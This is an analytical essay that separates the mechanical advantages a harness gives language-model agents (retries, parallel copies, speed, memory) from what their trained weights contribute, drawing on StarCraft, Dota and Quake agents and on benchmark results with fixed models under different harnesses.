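# Mechanical Advantages of Language-Model Agents: What the Harness Supplies and What the Weights Learn

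## Harnesses, weights and mechanical advantages

A language-model agent is a large language model running inside ordinary software, called the harness, that lets it act. The harness gives the model files or web pages to read, runs the commands it writes, and often restarts it when an attempt fails. Such agents often do well by running many copies, retrying and working fast, and it is hard to say how much of that success comes from the model and how much from the software and hardware around it. A simpler form of this question came up some years earlier about programs that play video games.

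In January 2019, DeepMind broadcast matches in which its agent AlphaStar beat two professional players of StarCraft II, a real-time war game. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute (APM), which is below professional pace. But in a blog post about the matches, Irpan (2019) reports that viewers spotted bursts of 900 and even 1,500 APM, far above any human's speed. Many observers concluded that the agent had won through speed and accuracy. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right, though he found the comparison with humans harder to make than it looks.

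A coding agent's harness could receive one request, start eight copies of the model, and keep the copy whose program passes the tests. The commercial code editor Cursor comes close to this. It can run up to eight agents on a single prompt, each in its own copy of the code, according to Techzine's *Cursor 2.0 introduces parallel agents and new model*. Version 2.2 added a step that compares the finished runs and recommends one, although a "judge" agent makes that choice rather than a set of tests.

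Both agents have mechanical advantages, but AlphaStar's own neural network chose when to issue each command. In the coding example, none of the eight copies has to be faster or cleverer than a single agent working alone, or to refer to the other seven in its output.

### What training changes and what it leaves alone

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training changes; AlphaStar has 139 million of them. They encode the policy, the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar's policy as taking in everything observed since the start of the game and outputting an action, the units to perform it, a target, and when to act next. In a language model, the observation is the text in front of it and the action is more text, some of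 which the harness reads as commands.

A popular account treats everything in an agent except the model as the harness. The slogan "Agent = Model + Harness" spread in early 2026, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) credits its popularity to a series of articles that Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain. Some papers use "scaffold" instead, and *SIA* (2026) treats the two words as equivalent. Read literally, the slogan is slightly too broad, because it would include the computer chips. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) define the harness more narrowly as the software layer between the model and its environment. They exclude the weights, the training data and the environment itself, such as the code that a programming agent edits. They divide the layer into eight components, including orchestration (how the agent splits up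 a task and when it stops), context and memory, tools, permissions, and a runtime that handles retries and time limits. A harness is therefore the prompts, tools, control code and limits through which a model runs as an agent. This definition excludes the machines that run the model, though they can also supply an advantage because they affect how fast it writes.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights by trial and reward. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout. A program or another model scores the attempt, and an update to the weights makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. Much recent work on language-model agents uses a method called group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which scores each rollout against the average of a group of rollouts on the same task. If G rollouts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, then in the simplest version rollout i receives

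A_i = r_i − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

and the update makes its actions more or less likely according to the sign and size of A_i. Suppose that two of eight rollouts succeed and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed, every score is zero. The same happens if all eight fail, and Wei, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBandit*, note that such a group contributes almost nothing to learning. GRPO therefore learns from differences between attempts, and anything in the harness that evens out the results, or spreads them apart, affects what the model can learn.

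Wei and colleagues write the agent's behaviour as π_θ(τ | x, h), the probability of a rollout τ given a task x and a harness h, where θ stands for the weights. Training the weights changes θ and leaves h as the engineers wrote it. If the engineers later change h, the same weights can produce quite different rollouts. The weights and the harness are less separate than the notation suggests, though. Gertler and colleagues point out that developers train models with particular harnesses, and the weights may come to fit them.

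A mechanical advantage is an edge from speed, precision, number of copies or number of attempts. Strategic competence is skill in choosing and adapting plans, and it still helps when speed, copies and attempts are held equal. The effect of extra attempts is usually measured with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a modest single-attempt success rate (pass@1) can have a high pass@8, and a harness that can recognise a successful attempt can run the model eight times and return that one.

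In practice, mechanics and strategy overlap. In StarCraft, "micro" is the close control of units in a fight. It takes dexterity, but Irpan observes that it also involves many quick decisions about whether to engage or withdraw, which depend on position, the mix of units and guesses about the rest of the enemy's army. Similarly, when a coding agent divides a job among copies of itself, the extra copies are a mechanical advantage, but dividing the job well takes planning.

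### Mechanics before strategy

One argument about game agents, which may or may not carry over to language models, holds that agents trained to win learn mechanics before strategy. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Training rewards winning.
2. A small mechanical improvement pays at once, while a new strategy pays only when it is complete.
3. So an agent under no constraint improves its mechanics first, and may stop there.

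Vinyals and colleagues say they designed AlphaStar's learning algorithm to maximise the win rate, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The main agents also received rewards for following build orders taken from human games, and were penalised for straying from human play. DeepMind (2019) said of the training league that "playing to win is insufficient", so some agents in the league had the job of exposing the main agents' flaws.

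Vinyals and colleagues also make the point about new strategies. They imagine a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them naively, it will perform worse, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the sequence of thousands of steps that would make aircraft worthwhile. They do not add that small mechanical gains improve performance immediately. Irpan comes closest when he writes that the player with the higher APM will win if all other skills are equal, but he is comparing players at their current skill, not describing the order in which they learn. The claim is plausible, since a unit that retreats half a second sooner is more likely to survive under almost any plan, but it is an inference from these sources, and none of these writers argues for it.

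Those who support the conclusion all qualify it. Irpan wrote that if superb control of one unit, the Stalker, really was a "crutch" that kept AlphaStar from stronger strategies, then tighter speed limits should force it to learn something new, and that if they did not, that would be worth knowing too. Vinyals and colleagues later found that loosening the limit on actions made the agent weaker. They suggested that this was "possibly" because it learned to refine small-scale tactics at the expense of diverse strategies.

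There are reasons to doubt the argument even for games. Irpan recalls older StarCraft bots that used thousands of APM and were nowhere near professional level. He also quotes the commentator Day[9], who calls it an illusion that human players must perfect their mechanics before getting to strategy. Professionals make mechanical mistakes all the time and still play strategically. The pattern the argument sets out to explain may also have a different cause. A 2019 LessWrong post, *AlphaStar*, found the agent's unit control fantastic and its strategy thin, but attributed this to the enormous amount of trial and error needed to explore strategies and to a lack of causal reasoning. If that is right, slowing the agent down would not have made it a good strategist.

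The argument has a further problem when applied to language models, because a harness can supply a mechanical advantage that the model doesn't learn. AlphaStar's policy produced its bursts of actions, so training could refine them. But if a harness starts eight copies of a model whatever the model does, training has no such skill to refine, and it is unclear what "learning mechanics first" would mean. Whether the argument applies therefore has to be checked separately for each advantage.

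### Three questions to ask of any advantage

Who supplies the capacity? Who decides to use it? Was it present during training?

The harness usually supplies the advantage, though sometimes the hardware or the model itself does. Either the harness or the model may decide whether the advantage is used. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) asserts that the harness, not the model, always determines how an agent acts and how its work is organised, which seems too strong. In *CHART* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a search agent that may issue up to five searches in a single turn. This advantage is model-invoked, because the harness permits the five searches but the model chooses whether to send one or several. A harness-imposed advantage applies whatever the model does. Examples are automatic retries and best-of-N selection, in which the harness runs N attempts and keeps the best.

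Reinforcement learning can respond only to what happened in the rollouts, so a mechanical advantage can shape the weights only if it was present during training. Best-of-eight selection that a company adds to a product after training cannot have shaped the weights, but the same selection may have shaped them if it operated during training and determined the reward.

| Advantage | Who supplies the capacity | Who decides to use it | What presence in training would mean |
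|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies, best one kept | Harness and hardware | Harness, or the user who switches it on | The reward goes to the selected result |
| Automatic retries | Harness | Harness, after an error or a failed check | A success on a later try still earns the reward |
| Subagent tool | Harness | Model, by calling the tool | The tool is available and its results affect the reward |
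| Parallel tool calls | Harness, up to a cap | Model | The harness accepts several calls per turn, as in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues |
| Token speed | Hardware and choice of model | Mostly the operator | Rollouts face a time limit, or faster ones earn more |
| Context management | Harness | Harness, or the model where it keeps its own notes | Rollouts run long enough to need it |

Some of these rows could change with a few lines of code. An engineer can write subagents into the control flow, so that every task starts three of them, or offer them as a tool that the model may ignore. Both designs provide the same capacity, but only the tool gives the model a decision that reward can reinforce. Either the harness or the model can also handle context management (choosing, shortening and storing the text that the model sees). *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* lists compaction, the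 automatic shortening of a long history, among the steps that run regardless of the model, whereas the research agent in Gertler and colleagues' example writes and keeps working notes. Most of token speed has nothing to do with the harness. Techzine reports Cursor's claim that its own model runs four times faster than equally intelligent ones.

AlphaStar's speed also depended on both the harness and the weights. The game interface accepted exact commands at machine speed, and a separate monitoring layer capped how many could go through, so the capacity and its limit were both outside the weights. But the policy, which had trained under these conditions, chose to take many actions in one moment. In the table, parallel tool calls are the most similar to this case, and best-of-eight selection is the least.

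### Two meanings of "reliance"

One way a model can rely on its harness is interface dependence, in which a learned behaviour appears only under the wording, tools or format of the training harness. Zhang and colleagues provide a clear case. They used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model under one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a task), rewarding correct answers and proper formatting but not parallel search. After training, the model searched in parallel on 91% of its turns under that prompt, 45% under other prompts that called for parallel search, and 2% under prompts that did not mention it. The harness allowed five searches per turn throughout, so the decline came from the change in wording. Even when a further set of prompts stated this allowance without asking for parallel search, the model never used it.

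Resource dependence is a different condition. A model has it if withdrawing copies, retries or speed costs it more than the same withdrawal costs a comparable model trained without them. The comparison is essential, because nearly every agent does worse with fewer chances. A model that succeeds on half of its independent attempts will solve a task 75% of the time with two attempts and 50% with one, and that drop of 25 points says nothing about how the model was trained. Let model A train with the resource and model B without it, and let S be the score on the same tasks. The quantity of interest is

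D = [S(A, with) − S(A, without)] − [S(B, with) − S(B, without)]

and resource dependence means that D is above zero.

Even a positive D can mean two things. Suppose that B scores 75 with retries and 50 without. If A scores 85 and 50, then D is 10, and A has learned to use retries better without losing unaided ability. If A scores 75 and 40, D is again 10, but A is weaker than B without retries. Only the second result would support the worry behind mechanics-before-strategy, that an easy advantage crowds out other learning. Aleksi Pietikäinen made a similar claim about AlphaStar. According to Boing Boing, he argued that once DeepMind lifted the limits on click speed, the agent developed strategies that could not work without bursts of superhuman speed. Testing this hypothesis about resource dependence would require a comparable agent trained under tighter limits.

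Training may also have the opposite outcome, absorption, in which a benefit that the harness used to supply moves into the weights. For example, a model trained with a checking step might learn to catch its errors before the check runs, and then perform almost as well after an engineer removes the step.

The word "reliance" is often used for all of these possibilities, though they call for different remedies. A better prompt, or training under many prompts, may fix interface dependence, but rewording a prompt can't restore a second attempt that the harness no longer allows. Careless experiments can also confuse them. For example, deleting a subagent tool removes the extra workers and changes the list of tools that the model reads, so either change could lower the score. An experimenter can separate the two effects by reducing the number of subagents the tool may start while keeping its description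 the same, and then, in another run, restoring the number and rewriting the description.

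## Where the speed of game-playing agents came from

Part of AlphaStar's speed came from the interface that Vinyals and colleagues describe, although the agent is usually said to have learned to be fast. A human player has to find a unit on the screen, move the mouse to it and click. AlphaStar specified the units it wanted and a point on a 256 × 256 grid, and the game carried out the order. It could also select any set of units anywhere on the map, which humans do less flexibly by assigning groups to keys in advance. Neither ability came from training. A network with random weights would have had both through the same interface, though its commands would have been senseless.

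The network set how long it waited before its next observation. The wait averaged 370 milliseconds and could last several seconds, so the agent sometimes reacted late to surprises. In live games, computation and network delay added about 110 milliseconds. The commands then passed through the monitoring layer, which allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, or a sustained rate of 264 a minute. As stated, the rule limits the number of actions but not their spacing, so an agent could use its whole allowance in about a second by acting on 22 consecutive game steps of 45 milliseconds each.

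The policy learned some of its timing by imitation. Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on 971,000 human games to predict each of the player's actions, including the delay before the next one, so it began with roughly human pacing. The cap did not weaken this imitation-only version at all. The finished agent for Protoss, one of the game's three playable races, played ranked online games in 2019. It averaged 187 effective actions per minute (excluding redundant commands), slightly more than the human average of 165. Its 99.9th percentile was 503, far below the human figure of 739.

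### Bursts in the 2018 matches

The agent that beat two professionals in December 2018 was an earlier version that could act more often and received information from the whole map at once instead of through a movable camera. Korzekwa went through the replays of its five games against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. In the second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270, and its highest rate over five seconds was 495 APM to his 615. MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and the building that makes them, without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's came near the end, in the fight that probably decided the game, when it was moving units out of danger, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies and disabling others with a special ability, all of which needs precise timing.

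Korzekwa also measured 15 games between professionals. Outside combat, the players often reached 550 to 600 APM, because holding down one key can repeat an order many times a second. In combat, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. After discounting repeated clicks and orders to the base, he could not say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450. One player won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar never beat MaNa with a peak much under 500, and Korzekwa found 14 times when it averaged more than 400 over five seconds of fighting. This was his main reason for thinking that speed probably decided the matches.

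His method has weaknesses, most of which he lists himself. He is not an expert player, and he judged by eye which seconds counted as combat. His replay software could misplace events by a few seconds, which matters because the bins are only five seconds long. He chose fast players by asking on Reddit. These errors could change the number of bursts he counted, but they seem unlikely to close the gap between 350 and 500.

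Korzekwa writes that AlphaStar "seems to reserve" much of its action budget for the critical moment. Its average action rate is low, and its peak is high and comes during a fight. The monitoring layer can't have produced this pattern, because it counts actions regardless of what is happening on the map. Imitation is also an unlikely source, since the human peaks in his sample mostly fell outside combat. That leaves what the policy learned from reinforcement learning. But AlphaStar may not have been saving actions, since an agent with little to do between fights would show the same pattern. Evidence of saving would be AlphaStar holding back useful actions shortly before a fight because it was near its limit, and Korzekwa did not test for that.

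The interface also gave the agents an advantage by sparing them the work of moving a camera. DeepMind trained a version that had to use a camera for another game in January 2019, and MaNa beat it. Korzekwa suspects that this agent struggled with the added work of moving the camera and had trained for too short a time, about half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. Vinyals and colleagues later tested imitation-trained agents against the game's built-in "elite" bot. The agent with a camera won 87% of its games, and the agent without one won 96%.

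The 2019 agent played with the camera and the tighter cap, and it still ranked above 99.8% of human players. Its Protoss rating was 6,275, compared with 6,334 by the same calculation for Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the other professional from the December matches. He had lost those games 5–0, though he was playing a race he doesn't normally use. Wünsch, also an author of the paper, said the restricted agent's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. Korzekwa looked at replays that players believed were against the agent and found it walling itself into its own base and repeating tactics that had already failed. The two versions differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the 2019 agent reached about the level of a professional without superhuman bursts, so most of its strength against human players can't have depended on them.

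### Raising and lowering the limit

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different action limits and rated them by Elo, a scale based on game results. They set the rating of a bot that never acts to zero and used 11,000 games for each rating.

| Action limit, relative to AlphaStar's | Elo |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
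| No limit | 1,392 |

At the low end of the table, the agent was held to 10% of the limit, or about 26 non-duplicate actions a minute. Korzekwa, by his own account not much of a player, averages 50 APM. The agent still rated 1,145, while the elite built-in bot rated 603 on the same scale. It kept one mechanical advantage, the precision of its commands, but it could issue very few of them. The agent gets most of the benefit of speed by a quarter of the limit, and going from half to the full limit adds only four points.

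Above the normal limit, ratings fall. Doubling the allowance lowers the rating by 129 points, about as much as cutting the allowance to a quarter. This needs explaining, because an agent with a looser limit could always play exactly as the normal one does. If each agent trained under its own limit, as the paper's tentative explanation presupposes, the loss must come from training. The paper suggests that small-scale tactics crowd out diverse strategies. This fits the data, but so do other explanations. A looser limit allows many more sequences of actions, and exploring them may take longer. Training runs also vary by chance, and 11,000 games measure how strong one trained agent is, not how much a second run under the same limit would differ. The ratings also don't measure how varied each agent's strategies were, which the paper's explanation depends on.

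The setup was also simplified. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, for a limited number of training steps, and without the full league's "exploiter" agents, which look for flaws in other agents. Exploiters might have beaten an agent that focused entirely on unit control. If so, the full league would have shown a smaller loss.

The experiment provides little evidence about the order in which agents learn control and strategy. Each rating describes an agent at the end of training, and an agent could reach 1,392 by learning control first, strategy first or both together. To find the order, researchers would need to test a series of saved versions from each run, measuring unit control and choice of plan separately. The ratings also can't establish resource dependence, because each agent apparently played under the limit it had trained with, so there is no score for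 an agent trained without a limit and then slowed down.

AlphaStar also learned from human play before reinforcement learning began, whereas the mechanics-before-strategy argument is about an agent that discovers everything by trying to win. The imitation-only version already rated 936. In the same simplified setup, an agent trained without any human data reached 149, well below the built-in "very easy" bot at 418, and had apparently learned neither good mechanics nor good strategy.

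### Dota 2 and Capture the Flag

OpenAI Five was an agent for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five players who each control one hero. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the game runs at 30 frames per second and that the agent acted on every fourth frame, which gave each hero 7.5 actions a second whether or not anything was happening. They treat reaction time as the main measure of dexterity in Dota 2, since a player has far fewer units to command than in StarCraft. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for typical human visual reactions, and its reaction time did not depend on the state of the game. This steady timing looks much more like a property of the software than AlphaStar's bursts do. The interface also gave the agent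 all visible information at every step, while a human has to click around the map to see it.

Fixed code also handled some of the strategy. Scripts set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, controlled the courier that carries items to them, and selected which items to keep in reserve. Buying the right items is a large part of planning in Dota 2, so this partly reverses the usual picture, in which the harness supplies speed and the model supplies judgement. Berner and colleagues believed that the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts, but it won before they removed them. During the ten months of training, engineers also gave the policy control of more actions, such as "buyback", which immediately returns a dead hero to the game. They left out items that let a player control several units at once, which reduced the mechanical skill required.

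Berner and colleagues' account of how OpenAI Five's style changed has some bearing on the order of learning. Early in training, the agent preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. It won quickly if it got ahead, but could not recover if it fell behind. Later it learned to avoid fights and collect resources when it was losing. It therefore learned the strategy with quicker results first, as the second premise of the argument would predict. But choosing between fighting and gathering is a matter of planning, so this order is not evidence that dexterity came first. Berner and colleagues also warn that the style is hard to analyse rigorously and was probably influenced by their reward, which included signals for events such as deaths and the collection of resources as well as for winning.

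The Capture the Flag agents had less help from their interface, and their developers tested the effect of speed more directly. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play a version of the shooting game Quake III in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and acted through a simulated gamepad, but they responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80% of their shots ("tags"), compared with 48%. Humans had a finer view and finer control, and did better at long range, with 17% of their tags made from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5% of the agents' tags.

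The researchers then reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. Their win rate fell but stayed above that of humans. In a separate test, described in DeepMind's post on the project, the team trained agents whose observations were delayed by 267 milliseconds. If the delay adds to the normal response time, the total is about 525 milliseconds, close to the human figure. Strong human players beat these agents only 21% of the time.

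The first test removes an advantage after training, and the second withholds one from the start of training. Their results can't be combined into a measure of resource dependence, because one test concerned accuracy and the other reaction time. Together, they show that superior reflexes only partly explain the agents' wins. The agents also had some strategic weaknesses. IEEE Spectrum reports that two professional game testers, playing on a complicated map the agents had not trained on, came out ahead after six hours of practice. The testers studied the agents' preferred routes and worked out how to avoid them. On the usual random maps, they had won only 25% of games after twelve hours of practice.

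Jaderberg and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on the order of learning. At different points in training, they checked which of 200 facts about the game (for example, whether the agent was holding the flag) a simple statistical model could read from the agent's internal state. Information about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by the opponent's base and picking up the flag. Immediately useful knowledge of the flags came before knowledge related to tagging. The study didn't measure how well the agents aimed at each stage, so it only partly tests whether mechanics or strategy comes first. But the results go against the idea that agents master combat before they learn what the game is about, and they fit the weaker claim that agents first learn whatever brings reward soonest.

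In capture the flag, an agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The successful agents learned from an internal reward that weighted points for events such as capturing a flag, and a second training process adjusted the weights to produce more wins. AlphaStar had human games to learn from, and OpenAI Five had extra rewards. None of the three learned from winning alone. Which skills are rewarded soonest depends on how the reward is defined, so the order in which these agents picked up skills partly reflects their designers' choices.

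### Language models playing StarCraft II

With language models, engineers have mostly divided the work the other way. Calling a large model takes too long for close control of a fight, so ordinary code does the fast part. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduces an environment in which the model decides what to build, train and research and makes other broad strategic moves, while scripts handle exact positions and targets. The model produces several actions at once, and the game executes them from a queue. *SwarmBrain* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) similarly leaves quick tactical reactions to a state machine, a set of fixed rules that link conditions to responses. *LLM-PySC2* (2024) makes the division adjustable. Under "easy control" one commander model orders the army to attack, defend or retreat, and under "standard control" additional models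 direct the movements and skills of particular groups of units.

The built-in opponents in these experiments have ten difficulty levels, and the top three cheat. Ma, Mi and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo won 12 of 20 games at level 5, while a small model with 1.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on records of GPT-3.5's games, won 8 of 20. The fine-tuned models relied mainly on mass-producing a single unit, the Stalker. Twenty games are too few to tell whether the two models differ in strength, and the small model had learned some strategy from GPT-3.5. Still, such a small model came close enough to GPT-4-Turbo that the scripts probably account for much of the play at that level.

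Later systems improved on this mainly through better planning. In *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025) trained three small models on professional games, with each model specialising in a different style of army. GPT-4o-mini then combined their proposals into one plan that could cover several minutes. EpicStar, the agent in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), adds memory. Ahn and colleagues list its win rates as 67% at level 5 and 30% at level 6, against 55% and 8% for the 2023 system. The agent in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) uses a second model to predict the state of the game five seconds after a proposed action. It won 23% of 100 matches at level 7, while the plain 8-billion-parameter model won 5%.

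Two papers from September 2026 further reduce how often a large model is called during play. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for occasional planning and a small, fast model called JEV to pick each command from a list of legal ones. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), a coding agent writes a complete StarCraft program in advance, and the program then plays without calling any model.

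| System | What models decide during play | What code does | Results against built-in opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, Mi and colleagues | Production, research, broad army moves | Placement and targeting | 12 of 20 at level 5 (GPT-4-Turbo) |
| Ahn and colleagues | A plan of several minutes, revised after major events | Execution of the planned actions | 82% at level 7 and 16% at level 10 (Protoss against Zerg) |
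| Ma, Zhao and colleagues, full games | Goals (Astra) and one command at a time (JEV) | Placement, detailed orders, enforcement of spending plans | 4 of 4 at levels 5 to 7, loss at level 8 |
| Ma, Zhao and colleagues, battles only | A tactical plan and every unit's action | Lists of legal actions | 7 of 105 battles |
| Huang and Xiao | Nothing | Everything | 16, 5 and 12 of 16 at level 10 (programs by Astra) |

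Scripts can also limit a system. The planner of Ahn and colleagues won 82% of its level 7 games as Protoss against Zerg, but none as Terran against Zerg. They suggest that Terran needs closer control of units, which their system was not designed to provide. That may be right, but the system also won at most 14% of its games as Zerg at that level, so something besides Terran's needs must also have limited it.

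JEV-Star shows how few decisions a model needs to make when code does the rest. The system limits JEV to one request per second, and in the four games it won, 68% of JEV's choices were to wait. The other 916 choices were commands, about 17 a minute over 53 minutes of play. That is less than a tenth of AlphaStar's average rate, but the two counts aren't equivalent, because local code can turn a single JEV command such as "attack" into many orders. The code also enforces some of the strategy. When Astra's plan calls for a new base, the harness can remove cheaper purchases from JEV's list until there is enough money. An earlier version without Astra had no such mechanism, never expanded, and failed to win in 20 minutes against level 2. The two versions differed in other parts of the interface too, so Ma, Zhao and colleagues don't attribute the whole improvement to planning.

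The battle tests remove most of this help. JEV chose an action for every unit, and the game paused until all the answers had arrived, so slow responses did not put it at a disadvantage. The system still won only 7 of 105 battles and destroyed 38% of enemy units on average. One reason may be that JEV chose each unit's action independently, so nothing stopped several units from wasting their fire on the same target. More time for each decision did not give these models the close control that AlphaStar's network had learned, a weakness that scripts compensate for in full games. However, neither JEV nor Astra was trained on the task.

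Huang and Xiao show that a language model can also build its own mechanical advantage. They gave each coding agent a description of the game, access to its low-level interface and an empty file, then tested the finished program on maps and random seeds it had not seen. The program acts at machine speed, but a model wrote the rules for using that speed, including the strategy. In one session, a program won a game but nearly ran out of time. The agent found that the problem was not execution speed, because the program's army had no record of where enemy buildings were and was wandering instead of hunting for them. The agent added a systematic search, and after that the same scenario took 67% less game time.

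Every model in the study had the same machine-speed interface, but their results varied widely. At the "Elite" level, programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, those by its successor Fable 5 won 59% on average, and three by Astra won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 games. At level 10, every program by Fable 5 lost all its games. Astra and the Claude models wrote their code in different harnesses, which may account for part of the difference between them. But Opus and Fable both used Claude Code, so the jump from zero to 59% is harder to attribute to the harness. It is unclear from the win counts whether the better programs controlled their units more skilfully or followed better plans.

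## What the harness adds when the weights stay fixed

Huang and Xiao compared different models behind one StarCraft interface. Other experiments keep the model fixed and change the harness, the number of attempts or the speed, so different weights can't explain differences in the results. The gains range from undetectable to 80 percentage points. They tend to be large when the model gets something it can't provide for itself, such as a way to run code or a record of its earlier work, and small when the harness adds organisation that a strong model can manage alone.

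### Retries and the choice of an answer

The simplest change is to run the model several times on each problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems reported in real software projects. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 independent attempts, at least one succeeded on 56% of the problems, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Five attempts solved more problems than single attempts by two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost less than a third as much.

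Still, the extra attempts helped less than the single-attempt rate would suggest. If every attempt at every problem had a 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would solve about 58% of the set and 250 would solve practically all of it. Five attempts actually solved just under 30%. Some problems were easy for the model, while others were nearly or entirely beyond its ability, and 44% of the set remained unsolved after 250 attempts. Retries help only when the weights already give the model some chance of solving a problem. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect saw too little code in training, solved no problems in a competitive programming set, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

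The harness also has to pick out a correct attempt when it has one. Brown and colleagues distinguish coverage, which amounts to pass@k, from precision, which is how often the harness can pick out the correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, the tests that grade the benchmark also identified the successful attempts, so the 56% score assumes perfect selection. A programmer with a new bug rarely has such tests ready.

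Without a reliable checker, most of the gain from repeated sampling can disappear. On the MATH benchmark, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when the harness chose an answer by majority vote or by a second model's scores, accuracy rose from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. Thousands of extra samples add coverage on problems where the correct answer is rare, and a majority vote fails on those problems. Coverage may also exaggerate the model's ability, since a few of 10,000 answers to a maths problem could be right by luck.

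Selecting the best submission is still difficult with newer models. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from public machine-learning competitions, giving each run one graphics processor and up to 24 hours. The agents never see the hidden test scores, so the harness has to choose among submissions using the agents' own validation scores. With GLM 5.2, best-of-N selection chose submissions that ranked 6.8 percentile points lower against human entries than the best ones available.

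The same study ran three copies of an agent in parallel on 14 competitions. The best submission rose from the 69th to the 72nd percentile, but the chosen submission rose only from 66.5 to 67.8. The share of competitions in which the chosen submission earned a medal fell from 55.7% to 52.4%. All of these differences are within the margin of error. The three copies also had to share one machine and one time limit, which makes extra copies less useful, whereas Brown and colleagues let total computation grow with the number of attempts.

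### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

A much larger effect has come from changing what a model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

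Those two scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Matching the settings gives a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
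| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort greatly affects Astra's score under the Standard harness but hardly changes it under the Provider Adapter. Astra scored far higher at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest setting with the Standard harness. Preserved reasoning alone can't easily explain the gain in the bottom row, because a model set to no reasoning effort should have little hidden reasoning to preserve. Some of the gain may come from how the Provider Adapter keeps and compacts the rest of the history. The Provider Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved under both harnesses.

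OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, and it has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make the general finding credible.

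This may not be an advantage at all, let alone a mechanical one. Astra got no additional copies or attempts, and the games are turn-based, so speed alone didn't help it. A human player remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and in that respect the Provider Adapter removes a handicap. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparison between companies, and because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it decides to keep. These are reasonable grounds for using the Standard harness as a test, but they don't make it a neutral baseline for measuring how much the Provider Adapter adds.

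### Harnesses that work for several models

In the ARC-AGI-3 comparisons, engineers adapted the harness to a company's own models. In *HarnessNet*, Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harness developed with one model would also help others. They froze several small models and had a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the surrounding code after each batch of failures. In one experiment, four instances of Qwen3.5-9B worked together on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The model completed 12% of 109 test tasks by itself, 17% with the first version of the harness, and 70% with the final one.

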